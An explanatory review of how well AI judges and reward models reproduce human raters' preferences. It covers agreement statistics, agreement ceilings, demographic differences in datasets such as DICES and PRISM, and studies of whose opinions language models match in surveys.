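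The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.583 between o3 and the mean human rating, but 0.320 between each person and the mean of the other raters. The confidence intervals are far apart, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Sturgeon and colleagues take this as support for the view that AI judges are good relative to crowdworkers, whom they don't regard as a source of ground truth. When they looked at cases where o3 and the crowdworkers disagreed, they tended to side with o3. But o3 was applying the researchers' own rubric, so this is better evidence that it had learned the designers' norms than that it had learned the public's.

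An AI can predict an average judgement better than individual people can simply by making fewer random errors, as Anthropic's reward model may have done. Combining several people's labels gives much the same advantage. The most common label among three of OpenAI's labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for single labels, although no labeller's judgement had improved.

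An AI judge can match the average human rating closely and still get a minority badly wrong. Suppose a user asks whether to quit her job, and five people rate two responses out of 10. The first response sets out the considerations and leaves the decision to her, and the second tells her to quit. Four raters give the first response 8 and the second 4. The fifth rater thinks that someone who asks for a decision should get one, and gives the first 3 and the second 9. The mean ratings are 7 and 5. A judge that gives 8 and 4 is within a point of each mean and ranks the responses in the same order as the means, but it reverses the fifth rater's order. If the fifth rater's view is common in some group, the judge will repeatedly be wrong about that group, even while tracking the overall mean better than most individuals do.

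Another weakness of the standard is that it becomes easier to meet when people disagree. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a dataset in which five people judged whether one sentence follows from another. Overall, the AI's agreement with the majority label (an alpha of 0.72) was slightly higher than people's agreement with each other (0.70). They then sorted the items by how much people had agreed. On the most disputed 16% of items, the AI scored 0.37 and people scored 0.04. On the 58% where all five people gave the same answer, the AI scored 0.83 and people scored 1. The overall scores were close because they combined disputed items, where the AI scored much higher than people, with clear ones, where it scored lower.

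Part of the gap on the clear items arises because they were chosen for five people's agreement, which guarantees those five a perfect score. A sixth person would probably have disagreed with them on a few. The AI was Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and current models may do better. But the point about disputed items doesn't depend on the model. If two people give different labels, a third label chosen at random can't reduce their agreement, and Elangovan and colleagues showed in a simulation that even a random labeller can appear to perform reasonably well when enough items are disputed.

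*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) turned the argument into a formal test. It replaces one of three human labels for each item with the AI's label and checks whether agreement among the three labels falls by more than a small margin. The test works well when there is a right answer. On a set of photographs with known labels, it accepted eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

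Omar and colleagues simulated a larger and a smaller group with different correct labels. An AI that followed the larger group usually passed their test, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the pool. They say that an AI can pass without being aligned with a smaller group, and suggest running the test within each group if that alignment matters. An AI also passes their ordinary test if it makes the labels more consistent than people's, even by overriding a minority.

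They recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2 on the alpha scale, because below 0.1 even an AI that answers at random can begin to pass. Most of their datasets of preferences between AI-generated outputs fell below 0.2. Comparisons of AI and human feedback usually rely on this kind of preference, although the lowest agreement was for images, video and speech, not text.

The argument from agreement between people does show that, when a researcher needs one more label from a particular pool on similar items, an AI that passes a fair version of the test can replace a typical member of that pool with little loss. In an 80/20 pool, that typical member belongs to group A, the majority.

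### The agreement ceiling

The rate at which people match each other isn't the most that a judge could achieve. The agreement ceiling is the highest agreement a judge could reach with a group, given how far its members disagree among themselves. For a choice between two responses, the judge does best by always picking the one that more of the group prefers, so

agreement ceiling = average, over items, of the share of the group that prefers the more popular response

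If 80% of a group prefer the same one of two responses on each item, a judge can agree with group members at most 80% of the time on average. Two members chosen at random agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, so a judge that matched people as often as they matched each other would be 12 points below that maximum.

The agreement rate between people only narrows the ceiling to a range. If people agree 73% of the time, as OpenAI's researchers did, the ceiling could be anywhere from 73% to about 84%. It would be 73% if people were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and about 84% if every pair were equally disputed.

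A ceiling for the whole pool has the same defect as an average score, because it treats disagreement between groups as noise. On the questions about quarrels between neighbours, where all of A wants advice and all of B wants the assistant to stay out, the pooled ceiling is 80%. A judge that always agrees with A reaches that ceiling and appears to do as well as possible. But each group is unanimous, so its own ceiling is 100%, and the judge never agrees with B.

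A group's ceiling also helps to explain a low score. The AI judge in the first example matched B's labels 58% of the time. If B's ceiling were 60%, the judge would be doing almost as well as possible with a group whose members often disagree. If the ceiling were 90%, B would have fairly clear norms and the judge would have missed many of them. The human-trained model matched B 74% of the time, so B's ceiling must be at least 74%, and disagreement within B can't explain why the AI judge scored 16 points lower.

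To estimate a group's ceiling directly, researchers need several of its members to label the same items. They should also use one set of members to find the most popular response and another to measure agreement with it. Otherwise, the estimate will be too high when there are few labellers. If three people choose by tossing coins, for example, 75% of their labels will on average match their own majority, although the true ceiling is 50%. Elangovan and colleagues note that the OpenAI summary data and Anthropic's helpful and harmless data rely on one human label per item. OpenAI's labellers got 10 to 20% of their questions from a shared pool, but most of the labels in the best-known comparisons of AI and human feedback can't be used to calculate a ceiling for any group.

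## How far groups of raters differ on the same responses

Average ratings can hide disagreement between groups of raters. Most preference datasets can't be used to check for this, but a few newer ones link each rating to the rater's age, gender, ethnicity or country.

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected safety ratings of chatbot conversations. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had people from many countries talk to language models and score the answers. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) ran a large survey of which answers people prefer, then had a separate group of paid annotators help build a training dataset called Community Alignment.

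| Dataset | People | Countries | Task | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | 104 after quality checks | US | Rate all 350 conversations for safety | 16 specific questions, answered yes, no or unsure |
| DICES-990 | 173 before quality checks | US and India | Rate a share of 990 conversations for safety | 24 specific questions |
| PRISM | 1,500 | Born in 75 countries | Hold up to six conversations and score up to four models' answers | None on what makes an answer good |
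| Community Alignment survey | 15,000 | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | Pick one of four answers to each of 20 everyday prompts | Pick the answer you prefer |
| Community Alignment dataset | 3,603 | The same five | Pick one of four answers at each turn of a conversation | Pick the answer you prefer, after a training phase |

### One conversation, two verdicts

In one conversation from the DICES dataset, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of 104 American raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) found in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* that 70% of the 23 Black raters called the conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Because the groups are so small, the true gap could be anywhere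 from about 7 to 60 percentage points. The researchers chose this conversation to illustrate their argument, so the gap is probably wider than usual.

For DICES-350, Aroyo and colleagues aimed to recruit equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, one for each combination of three generations and four ethnic groups. The raters judged conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something undesirable or unsafe. Every rater saw every conversation, so differences between groups can't be due to one group having seen worse conversations.

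The researchers removed 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. According to Homan and colleagues, they also looked for raters who disagreed with the others unusually often, then checked each flagged rater by hand. If any of the removed raters sincerely disagreed with the others, the published data understate how much people disagree.

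The 16 questions covered harm, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of safety policy. A single "yes" made the rater's overall verdict "unsafe". A rater who thinks a response could get someone hurt therefore counts the same as one who only thinks it takes a political side, and two groups with equal rates of "unsafe" verdicts may object to different things.

To separate the influences on a rating, Homan and colleagues pooled both parts of DICES, with 252 raters and about 101,000 verdicts, and fitted a multilevel model. In simplified form, it assumes that

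tendency to say "unsafe" = overall level + this rater's strictness + this conversation's severity + effects of the rater's traits

The rater's strictness matters because one harsh rater produces hundreds of verdicts, which a simpler analysis would treat as independent evidence about that rater's group.

Ethnicity alone made no clear difference to the ratings once the model held the other traits fixed. Gender probably made a difference, but there was only a 38% chance that it was a large one. Some combinations of gender and ethnicity had stronger effects, which an analysis of either trait alone would have missed. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, while the model estimated that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe.

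These estimates for combinations are uncertain. Dividing the 104 raters in DICES-350 by three generations, five ethnic groups and two genders gives 30 cells, with an average of between three and four people in each. Homan and colleagues also report that the model with combinations had roughly the same predictive power as the one without. They estimate that the odds of calling content unsafe were 3.12 times as high for Indigenous raters with no more than a high-school education as for White raters, but the plausible range is 0.79 to 15.71. Only ten raters, across all levels of education, were Indigenous.

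The effect of age was stronger, but the paper is inconsistent about its direction. The results section reports that older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings, while the discussion describes younger raters as stricter.

Groups also differed in how much their members agreed with each other. Aroyo and colleagues calculated each group's agreement ceiling, the share of its members who chose its most popular verdict. The ceiling was significantly higher for White raters and significantly lower for multiracial raters than for the other groups. The multiracial group was the smallest, but small size tends to inflate the ceiling, so it doesn't explain the low figure. An AI judge that predicted the most popular verdict equally well for both groups could still match White raters more often than multiracial raters.

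The widest systematic gap in the paper is between the raters and Google's own trust and safety experts, rather than between demographic groups. The experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and their label differed from the raters' majority verdict on 34% of them. On 30% of the conversations the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", and on 4% the reverse happened. These experts write the guidelines that other raters follow, so they may have been applying rules that these raters had never seen.

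### Changing the panel changes the winner

DICES records whether people find an answer acceptable. PRISM more closely resembles the comparisons of AI and human feedback because its participants scored competing answers from different models.

Kirk and colleagues recruited English speakers through Prolific in late 2023 and paid them £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. They matched the UK and US samples to the census on age, ethnicity and gender, though some skew remained. For the rest of the world, they ran 33 country studies with quotas, because otherwise most participants would have been European or North American. The whole sample still leans White, Western and educated.

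Participants first described their values and what they wanted from an AI. They then held two conversations on any topic, two on something important to them, and two on something people in their community disagree about. Up to four models answered each opening message in 50 words or fewer, and the participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers deliberately did not define a good answer.

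The ranking of the 21 models is based on an imagined person who keeps moving between models and is more likely to move to one that tends to beat the current one. Each model's score is the share of time this person eventually spends at it. The ranking depended on who did the rating. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's palm-2 dropped four places among participants in the US, llama-7b dropped seven in Asia, and mistral-7b rose seven in Africa. These models are now outdated, but the method could show similar shifts among current ones.

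Some of this movement is probably chance. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the scores of the top ten models varied so much that any of several could come first. Some of it may also come from topic, since zephyr-7b did well in conversations about controversies and poorly in open-ended ones, while claude-2 did the reverse. Participants in two regions could therefore rank the models differently because they chose different topics, even if their tastes were the same.

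People from different backgrounds chose somewhat different topics. Women and non-binary people talked about gender more often than men did, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region. But these tendencies were modest, and most clusters of similar prompts came from people about as diverse as a random sample. For example, fourteen participants, half of them religious, asked whether God exists. Differences in people's scores persisted even when the researchers compared nearly identical prompts.

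Kirk and colleagues used PRISM data to simulate a small panel choosing a model for everyone. They drew a panel from the US sample, found the model it rated highest on average, and calculated how much the whole sample, or some part of it, would like that model. They repeated this for representative panels of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people, and for panels of 100 men, 100 White people and 100 people aged 45 or over.

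Smaller panels more often chose a model that the population liked less, and panels of men made worse choices for the whole sample than representative panels of the same size. All-White panels did better than representative panels of 100 when judged by the average rating across the whole US sample, but the models they chose left non-White participants worse off, which the average alone would not show. All-White panels may have done better on average because White participants made up most of the sample, so these panels estimated the majority's favourite with less noise.

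No choice of panel could have pleased everyone. In the US, even the model that did best on this measure was a participant's top choice only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others. Picking at random would give 25%.

### Pairs that leave nothing to disagree about

Raters can express a disagreement in their preference labels only if the responses differ on the point in dispute. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would like the chatbot to affirm their faith, and others would prefer secular comfort. If both responses are secular, a religious rater and an atheist will probably choose the same one, because it is kinder or better written.

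The Bradley–Terry formula shows why more raters wouldn't help. Suppose that a rater's score for a response is its general quality q plus v × s, where s is 1 if the response mentions faith and 0 if it doesn't, and v is how much the rater wants that. The chance of preferring B to A then depends on

(q_B − q_A) + v × (s_B − s_A)

When both responses are secular, s_B − s_A is zero, so v has no effect. Believers with v = 1 and atheists with v = −1 will then give the same labels on average, however many of them take part. If B mentions faith, A doesn't and the two are otherwise equally good, 73% of these believers will choose B, compared with 27% of the atheists.

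To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues compared people's choices with what models write. The polling firm YouGov recruited nationally representative samples in the five countries. For each prompt, participants chose from a Llama model's default answer and three answers the researchers had prepared, two expressing opposite values and one balanced. Most prompts contrasted either traditional with secular values, or "survival" values (which stress economic and physical security) with "self-expression" values (which stress individual autonomy). Political scientists use these two contrasts to describe the main differences between the world's cultures.

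People's choices spread widely in every country. Most people averaged near the middle, but a substantial minority leaned clearly towards each combination of values. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts freely. In English, almost every answer set scored in the secular and self-expression region, which contained only 41% of the people's scores. Among four answers from the same model, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time, and at least one expressed survival values 30% of the time.

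The 41% figure probably exaggerates the contrast. Each participant saw 20 prompts, of which about 14 concerned these two kinds of values, so a score for one of them may rest on only about seven choices. If people chose at random among the three prepared answers seven times, about a quarter would score below 0.35 or above 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the apparent variety among people is therefore noise, while the models' scores are steadier because each model answered every prompt. But noise can't explain why the models all leaned the same way or why traditional answers were so rare.

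Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, also found that models tend to give similar advice. They gave 25 models everyday dilemmas with two possible courses of action and told them to commit to one. On dilemmas that split people roughly evenly, repeated answers from the same model agreed more than 90% of the time on average. Single answers from ten models of different families still agreed at least 83% of the time. A developer who collects candidate responses from several companies' models may therefore get the same advice in different words.

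Models can write the missing answers when asked. Zhang and colleagues told one model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", without naming the values. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer from 30% to 53%.

They then tested whether this changed what a model could learn. An AI judge stood in for raters who held a given value. For each PRISM prompt, it chose the candidate response that best fitted that value, and they trained models on its choices. With ordinary candidates, the fine-tuned models moved towards the chosen value little more often than chance, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. With deliberately varied candidates, the fine-tuned models beat the original model about 70 to 90% of the time. The judge made mistakes, but it labelled all the datasets, so its mistakes are unlikely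 to explain such a large difference.

For the Community Alignment dataset, annotators on a data-labelling platform therefore chose among three deliberately varied responses and one default response. They made 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them in languages other than English. At least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts, enough to see how a group splits on a single item. The annotators, who are separate from the 15,000 people in the survey, earned between $28 and $90 an hour depending on country and education.

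Parity with a group of raters may not show that an AI judge shares their values. In Anthropic's early data, both responses in a pair usually came from the same model. If those pairs rarely differed in religious outlook, for example, an AI judge with thoroughly secular norms could match believers' labels almost as well as atheists', and the comparison would find parity with both groups. The two groups would have agreed about quality, but the comparison would not have tested whether the AI shared their views on faith.

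### How well demographics predict a rating

Attempts to predict individual people's ratings cast serious doubt on the claim that groups differ greatly. If groups generally judged differently, knowing a person's age, gender, ethnicity and education should help predict their ratings.

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) found that knowing four demographic traits of a rater barely helps a language model predict that person's ratings. The researchers combined five datasets in which 2,614 Americans had given about 147,000 ratings of texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment or safety. The safety ratings came from DICES-350. The researchers then trained a language model to predict each person's rating from the text alone, from the text plus the four traits, or from the text plus an ID number for that person.

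The traits improved the predictions a little when the model had been trained on other ratings by the same people, but the ID number improved them much more. When the model predicted ratings by people who were not in its training data, the traits made almost no difference.

The contrast between the two tests suggested that the model was using the traits to identify individual raters. If only one rater in the data is a Latino man in his early forties with a college degree, the model can learn his personal habits from that description. Orlikowski and colleagues checked this by separating raters with a unique combination of traits from those with a common one. Nearly all of the improvement came from raters with unique combinations.

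This is strong evidence against using a few demographic labels as a substitute for asking people. It also weakens the assumption behind reweighting, which is that the members of a group who labeled the data represent those who didn't. However, Orlikowski and colleagues point out that *When the Majority is Wrong* found demographic information more useful than ID numbers. Their own data came only from people in the US, and the four traits don't include politics or religion.

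Another reason fixed labels predict poorly may be that different parts of a person's identity matter for different items. In *Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026), 30 crowdworkers judged the fairness of short texts and said which aspects of their background felt relevant each time. Their answers shifted with the task. Someone might read one text as a parent and the next as an immigrant, and a fixed list of traits would not record the change. However, people don't always know what shapes their judgements, and 30 workers are too few to show how common such shifts are.

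Taubenfeld and colleagues provide contrary evidence about whole groups, not just individuals. They collected about 23,000 choices from 550 people, mostly in the US and UK, on 2,262 dilemmas. In each dilemma, one option showed more of a trait, such as empathy or assertiveness, than the other. The researchers calculated each group's support rate, which is how often its members preferred the option showing more of the trait.

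Support rates varied little between groups. Raters from England, the US and other countries all preferred the more empathetic option 42% of the time. Women did so 41% of the time and men 43%. The largest difference between age groups was on empathy, where people aged 18 to 34 preferred the more empathetic option 47% of the time, compared with 41 or 42% for the older groups. These figures are evidence against the idea that women, or British people, generally want softer advice than others do.

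A support rate averages over hundreds of dilemmas, though, so differences in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose 60% of younger raters and 40% of older ones choose the empathetic option on dilemmas about family, and the percentages are reversed on dilemmas about work. If there are as many family dilemmas as work dilemmas, both groups have a support rate of 50%, even though they differ by 20 points on every dilemma.

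The design of the dilemmas also pulls the groups' averages together. The researchers had a language model write some dilemmas where the trait was clearly the better choice, some where it was clearly the worse one, and some that were ambiguous. Groups that agree on the clear cases will have similar averages, whatever they think about the ambiguous ones. To find gaps on particular dilemmas, the researchers would need to compare the groups one dilemma at a time, which is hard with ten raters for each.

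### How a weak predictor can leave a wide gap

The poor predictions and the lynching conversation can both be right. Explained variance measures how much of the difference between *individual* ratings a trait accounts for, and most of that difference lies within groups. When two groups are the same size and each rating is a yes or a no, the share that group membership explains on one item is

share explained = (p_A − p_B)² / (4 × p × (1 − p))

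where p_A and p_B are the proportions of each group that say "unsafe", and p is the average of the two. Treating the Black and White raters as equal groups with rates of 70% and 36% gives a share of about 12%. A gap of 34 points, on a conversation chosen to show a striking difference, still leaves 88% of the variation unexplained, because three in ten Black raters didn't call it unsafe and more than a third of White raters did.

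Suppose that one conversation in 20 has a gap like this and the rest have none. If every conversation has the same average rate, group membership explains about 0.6% of the variance across the dataset. On the conversations with the gap, always guessing "unsafe" is right 53% of the time, and guessing based on the rater's group is right 67% of the time. Over the whole dataset, that 14-point improvement averages only 0.7 points, which a test like Orlikowski and colleagues' could easily miss.

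A gap between groups can determine each group's majority rating even if it hardly helps to predict one person's rating. If the true rates of "unsafe" ratings were 70% and 36%, a panel of 101 people from the first group would almost always have a majority for "unsafe", while a panel of 101 from the second would have one less than 1% of the time. Individual differences cancel out in a large panel, but a lean that its members share does not. A convergence test compares an AI with a group, so it has to account for this kind of difference.

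Homan and colleagues' model of the DICES ratings explained about 59% of the variance with terms only for the individual rater and the conversation. Adding demographic traits and the phase of data collection raised this to about 60%. That small increase may understate the influence of traits, because the rater term had already absorbed any strictness that members of a group share. Without the rater and conversation terms, the traits and the phase together explained 28%. Much of that may be due to the phase, because the last phase used a different set of conversations, a higher proportion of which experts had labelled unsafe.

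### Which items divide people

Gaps seem widest when the content concerns the raters' own group, as in the lynching conversation. Homan and colleagues also cite earlier research in which raters' demographics were more closely related to their judgments of anti-Black posts than to their judgments of merely vulgar ones. Despite their own results, Orlikowski and colleagues note that previous work found the strongest effects when the content concerned the raters' identity, as with LGBTQ raters and homophobic comments.

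Differences between groups may also depend on how severe the content is, although the evidence is thinner. The DICES model estimated that Indigenous raters had a 20% chance of saying "unsafe" for conversations that experts considered benign and a 53% chance for extreme ones. For White raters, the chance rose by only 11 points. Under the model, it is nearly certain that Indigenous raters reacted more strongly to severe content than White raters did, but there is only a 23% chance that the difference was large, and the estimate again rests on ten people.

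People also differ more about values than about competence. Before their conversations, PRISM participants rated the importance of various AI qualities from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, and ratings varied fairly little. Whether an AI should reflect the participant's own values averaged 54, with answers spread so widely that the researchers describe them as almost a bell curve. These differences are between individuals and need not follow demographic lines, but they suggest that two panels are more likely to disagree about a question on abortion than about the accuracy of a summary.

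The mix of prompts therefore affects how far apart groups appear. About 22% of the DICES-350 conversations concerned race and another 14% politics, far more than one would expect among everyday requests. A comparison of AI and human feedback that uses mostly everyday requests will tend to find that groups agree, while the same raters will disagree more about provocative conversations.

Harmless-looking prompts can also divide people. The Community Alignment survey used ordinary requests for travel tips and writing help, and people still disagreed when the answers expressed different values. The message about a loss would not appear on most lists of controversial topics, yet believers and atheists can split over one pair of answers to it and fully agree on another. Researchers who want contested items therefore have to look at the candidate responses as well as the prompts.

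## Which groups language models match in surveys and as judges

When groups of people answer a question differently, no model can match all of them equally well. Since 2023, researchers have measured which groups models match most closely, first with opinion poll questions and later by testing the reward models and AI judges that supply feedback during training. An AI judge that matches one group best will look better when it is compared with raters mostly from that group than with other raters.

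### Scoring how closely two sets of answers match

Most of these studies compare distributions of answers. A group's distribution is the share of its members who chose each option. A model's usually comes from the probabilities it gives the option letters (A, B, C and so on) just before answering. Opinion alignment is how closely the two distributions match, averaged over many questions.

The options in a poll often have an order, such as "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not much" and "not at all". If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer to them than one that answers "not at all", and the measure should reflect that. Earth mover's distance (EMD) does. It treats one distribution as piles of earth and asks how much work it would take to reshape them into the other, where moving all the earth by one option counts as 1. For K ordered options,

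EMD = sum of |Pₖ − Qₖ| for k = 1 to K − 1

where Pₖ is the share of the model's answers on option k or an earlier one, and Qₖ is the same share for the group. The distance can't exceed K − 1, which happens when the model and the group sit at opposite ends of the scale. Dividing by that maximum gives a score between 0 and 1:

alignment = 1 − EMD / (K − 1)

Suppose a poll asks how much say parents should have over what schools teach, and a group's answers to the four options split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. A model's answers split 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The group's running totals are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and the model's are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The differences add up to 1.0, so the alignment is 1 − 1.0/3, or 0.67. The table adds two more invented models.

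| Invented model | Its answers | EMD | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leans the opposite way from the group | 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Always gives the group's most popular answer | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Answers at random | 25% each | 0.5 | 0.83 |

The measure penalises a model for being more certain than the group, so the model that always gives the group's favourite answer scores no higher than the one that leans the opposite way, and random answers score higher than both. Even a model with no opinions can score 0.8.

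### What the opinion polls showed

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a test built from 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. It compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now obsolete, with those of 60 groups defined by traits such as politics, religion, income and age. Each group's answers were closer to those of the US public as a whole than any model's were. Most models' answers were about as far from the public's as Democrats' and Republicans' answers on climate change are from each other.

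Base models, which have only learned to predict text, came closest to people with low incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI's feedback-trained models came closest to people who were liberal, wealthy and well educated. For example, OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.801 for how closely it matched people earning under $30,000 a year and 0.777 for people earning $100,000 or more. The feedback-trained text-davinci-003 scored 0.692 and 0.708, so it was closer to the richer group but matched both groups less well than davinci did. AI21's feedback-trained model resembled the base models, so human feedback doesn't always have this effect.

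OpenAI's scores dropped partly because text-davinci-003 was so certain in its answers. On most questions, it gave more than 99% of its probability to a single option, and it approved of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time. Santurkar and colleagues also compared it with an exaggerated version of each group, in which the most popular answer took nearly all the votes. Its answers were close to those of the exaggerated liberals and moderates. An AI judge usually has to pick one response, so matching a group's most popular answer may matter more for its labels than matching the group's spread of opinion.

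All nine models matched some groups poorly, including people aged 65 or over, widowed people and people who often attend religious services. The liberal lean did not extend to every topic, since even text-davinci-003 was closer to conservatives on religion.

The researchers then told the models which of 22 groups to answer for on 500 contentious questions. The prompt gave the group as an answer to an earlier survey question, as a short self-description, or as an instruction to pretend to be a member. For each question, the researchers kept whichever version best matched the group's real answers. This gave prompting an advantage it wouldn't have in practice, because a developer without those answers couldn't choose the best version. Even so, most models improved only modestly, and the gaps between groups remained.

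*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. The study tested one Anthropic model that the company trained with both human feedback and Constitutional AI. Its measure, one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, ignores the order of the answer options, so its scores can't be compared with those from OpinionQA.

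The model's answers were closest to those of people in the US, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. On some questions, its answers were far from everyone's. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, it gave a probability of 1.35% to "a strong economy", which 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose.

The model's constitution included principles encouraging it to consider perspectives from outside the US. These evidently didn't remove the lean, and nobody can tell whether they reduced it, because there was no second model without them for comparison. Durmus and colleagues also varied the amount of human feedback training and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model matched. OpinionQA had suggested a large effect, but it compared separate commercial models that may have differed in other ways.

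Asking the model how someone from a given country would answer brought its answers closer to that country's on average, but the answers were sometimes caricatures. About 31% of both Russians and Americans say that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer 0.8% of the time by default and 73.9% of the time when asked to answer as a Russian. It hardly ever chose "morally acceptable" for Russians, though 42% of them do. Translating the questions didn't help. When the researchers asked in Russian, the model still answered more like Americans than like Russians.

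### Do the answers express opinions at all?

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) found in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* that the letter labelling an answer has a large influence on whether a model picks it. Tests like these assume that the model chooses an answer for its content. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, on matters such as sex, health insurance and income. They shuffled the options, so a model with no preference between letters would choose "A" as often as any other letter. All the models deviated substantially from this, and the smaller ones often gave the same letter nearly every time.

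Averaging over the shuffled orders cancels out this bias. The models' answers were then spread almost evenly over the options, whatever the question. On average, they were no closer to the US population's answers than to a perfectly even spread. Further training to follow instructions made answers vary more from question to question, but it brought only models with more than 70 billion parameters clearly closer to the census data.

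A model can appear to match one group better than another because the first group disagrees more among itself. Suppose a model spreads its answers evenly over four options. A group that splits 30%, 25%, 25% and 20% will have an alignment of 0.95 with it, and a group that splits 70%, 20%, 5% and 5% will have an alignment of 0.65. The higher score is not evidence that the model shares the first group's outlook. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the amount of disagreement within each group explained how groups ranked on the opinion surveys used in earlier studies, as well as on the census questions.

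Wording matters too. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, a 2023 study of survey design, found that changing the order of the options shifted the answers of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model by 46 points on its scale. On the same questions, small typing errors that shouldn't matter at all shifted them by about 12. In a smaller Llama 2 model, the choice between "allow" and "forbid" shifted answers by 60 points, according to *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*

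Santurkar and colleagues anticipated some of this. They repeated their analysis with other prompts and with the options in different orders, and they report that their results held. This answers the charge that one particular order produced the findings. It is a weaker answer to the charge that models respond almost at random, because shuffling the options is what reveals random responses. The extreme certainty of text-davinci-003 doesn't rule this out by itself, since a model can be certain of a letter rather than the option beside it, and its responses would then be spread evenly across the options after shuffling.

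People also rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wang and colleagues in which models' survey answers did not consistently match what the same models wrote freely. OpinionQA suggests a similar problem. Developers encourage feedback-trained models to avoid taking sides on contentious issues, yet these models refused to answer as little as 1 or 2% of the time when given answer options. Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether the liberal lean they measured would appear in conversation.

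This last objection has less force for an AI judge, whose job is to choose between labelled options. Order effects that would mislead a pollster become part of the judge's preference labels, which is why Lee and colleagues showed their judge every pair in both orders. A model's opinions about abortion or the economy are still only indirect evidence of how it will compare two answers to someone with noisy neighbours. Testing the reward models and judges themselves gives more direct evidence.

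### Reward models agree on the order of groups

Because reward models only output scores, they can't refuse or give an unusable reply. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used this property to test seven openly available reward models. Each model scored every answer option for each question, and Elle converted the scores into probabilities with a version of the Bradley–Terry formula. Elle then compared the resulting distributions with people's answers to 493 OpinionQA questions and with PRISM, in which people from many countries scored models' answers.

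The choice of reward model affected the overall match far more than the choice of group did. On PRISM, alignment with all participants ranged from 0.732 for the worst model to 0.930 for the best. The order of the groups varied less between models. On OpinionQA, the average correlation between two models' rankings of the groups was 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The rankings were most similar for income groups (0.91) and also close for political party (0.83) and age (0.80). They were much less similar for education (0.42) and ethnicity (0.30).

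The best-matched groups were Southerners and people with less formal education. People with incomes under $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low. This resembles OpinionQA's result for base models but is nearly the opposite of its result for OpenAI's feedback-trained models.

One possible explanation is that some reward models produce flat distributions. If a reward model scores two answers at 1.2 and 0.4, the conversion gives the first a probability of 69%. If another model scores the same answers at 0.12 and 0.04, the probability is 52%. The second model will match divided groups better, although both models prefer the same answer. Differences in overall alignment may therefore reflect how widely a model spreads its scores as much as which answers it favours.

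The stable order of groups could also arise because reward models spread their answers fairly evenly across the options. Every reward model that does this will be closest to the most divided groups, which are the same each time. Elle's finding is consistent with a bias that reward models share, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' explanation would also predict it.

Elle argues that the stable order of the groups matters because training depends on relative scores, but those scores are for responses, not groups. Two reward models could rank 60 groups identically, yet prefer different answers to many questions and so train different models.

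Describing a group in the prompt did little to make reward models match that group. Elle tried the same three methods as Santurkar and colleagues, and most models matched the target groups better with no description. The differences were statistically significant but small. On a separate test of stereotypes, describing a group made two of five models more likely to prefer stereotyped sentences and one less likely.

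Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, and several of these reward models were small even for that time. The pattern might not hold for the private reward models that large companies use.

### The default match of AI judges

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, asked whose judgements an AI judge reproduces when nobody tells it whose to give. They tested 23 openly available models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Eleven came in both a base version and an instruction-tuned version, which the developer had trained further to follow instructions.

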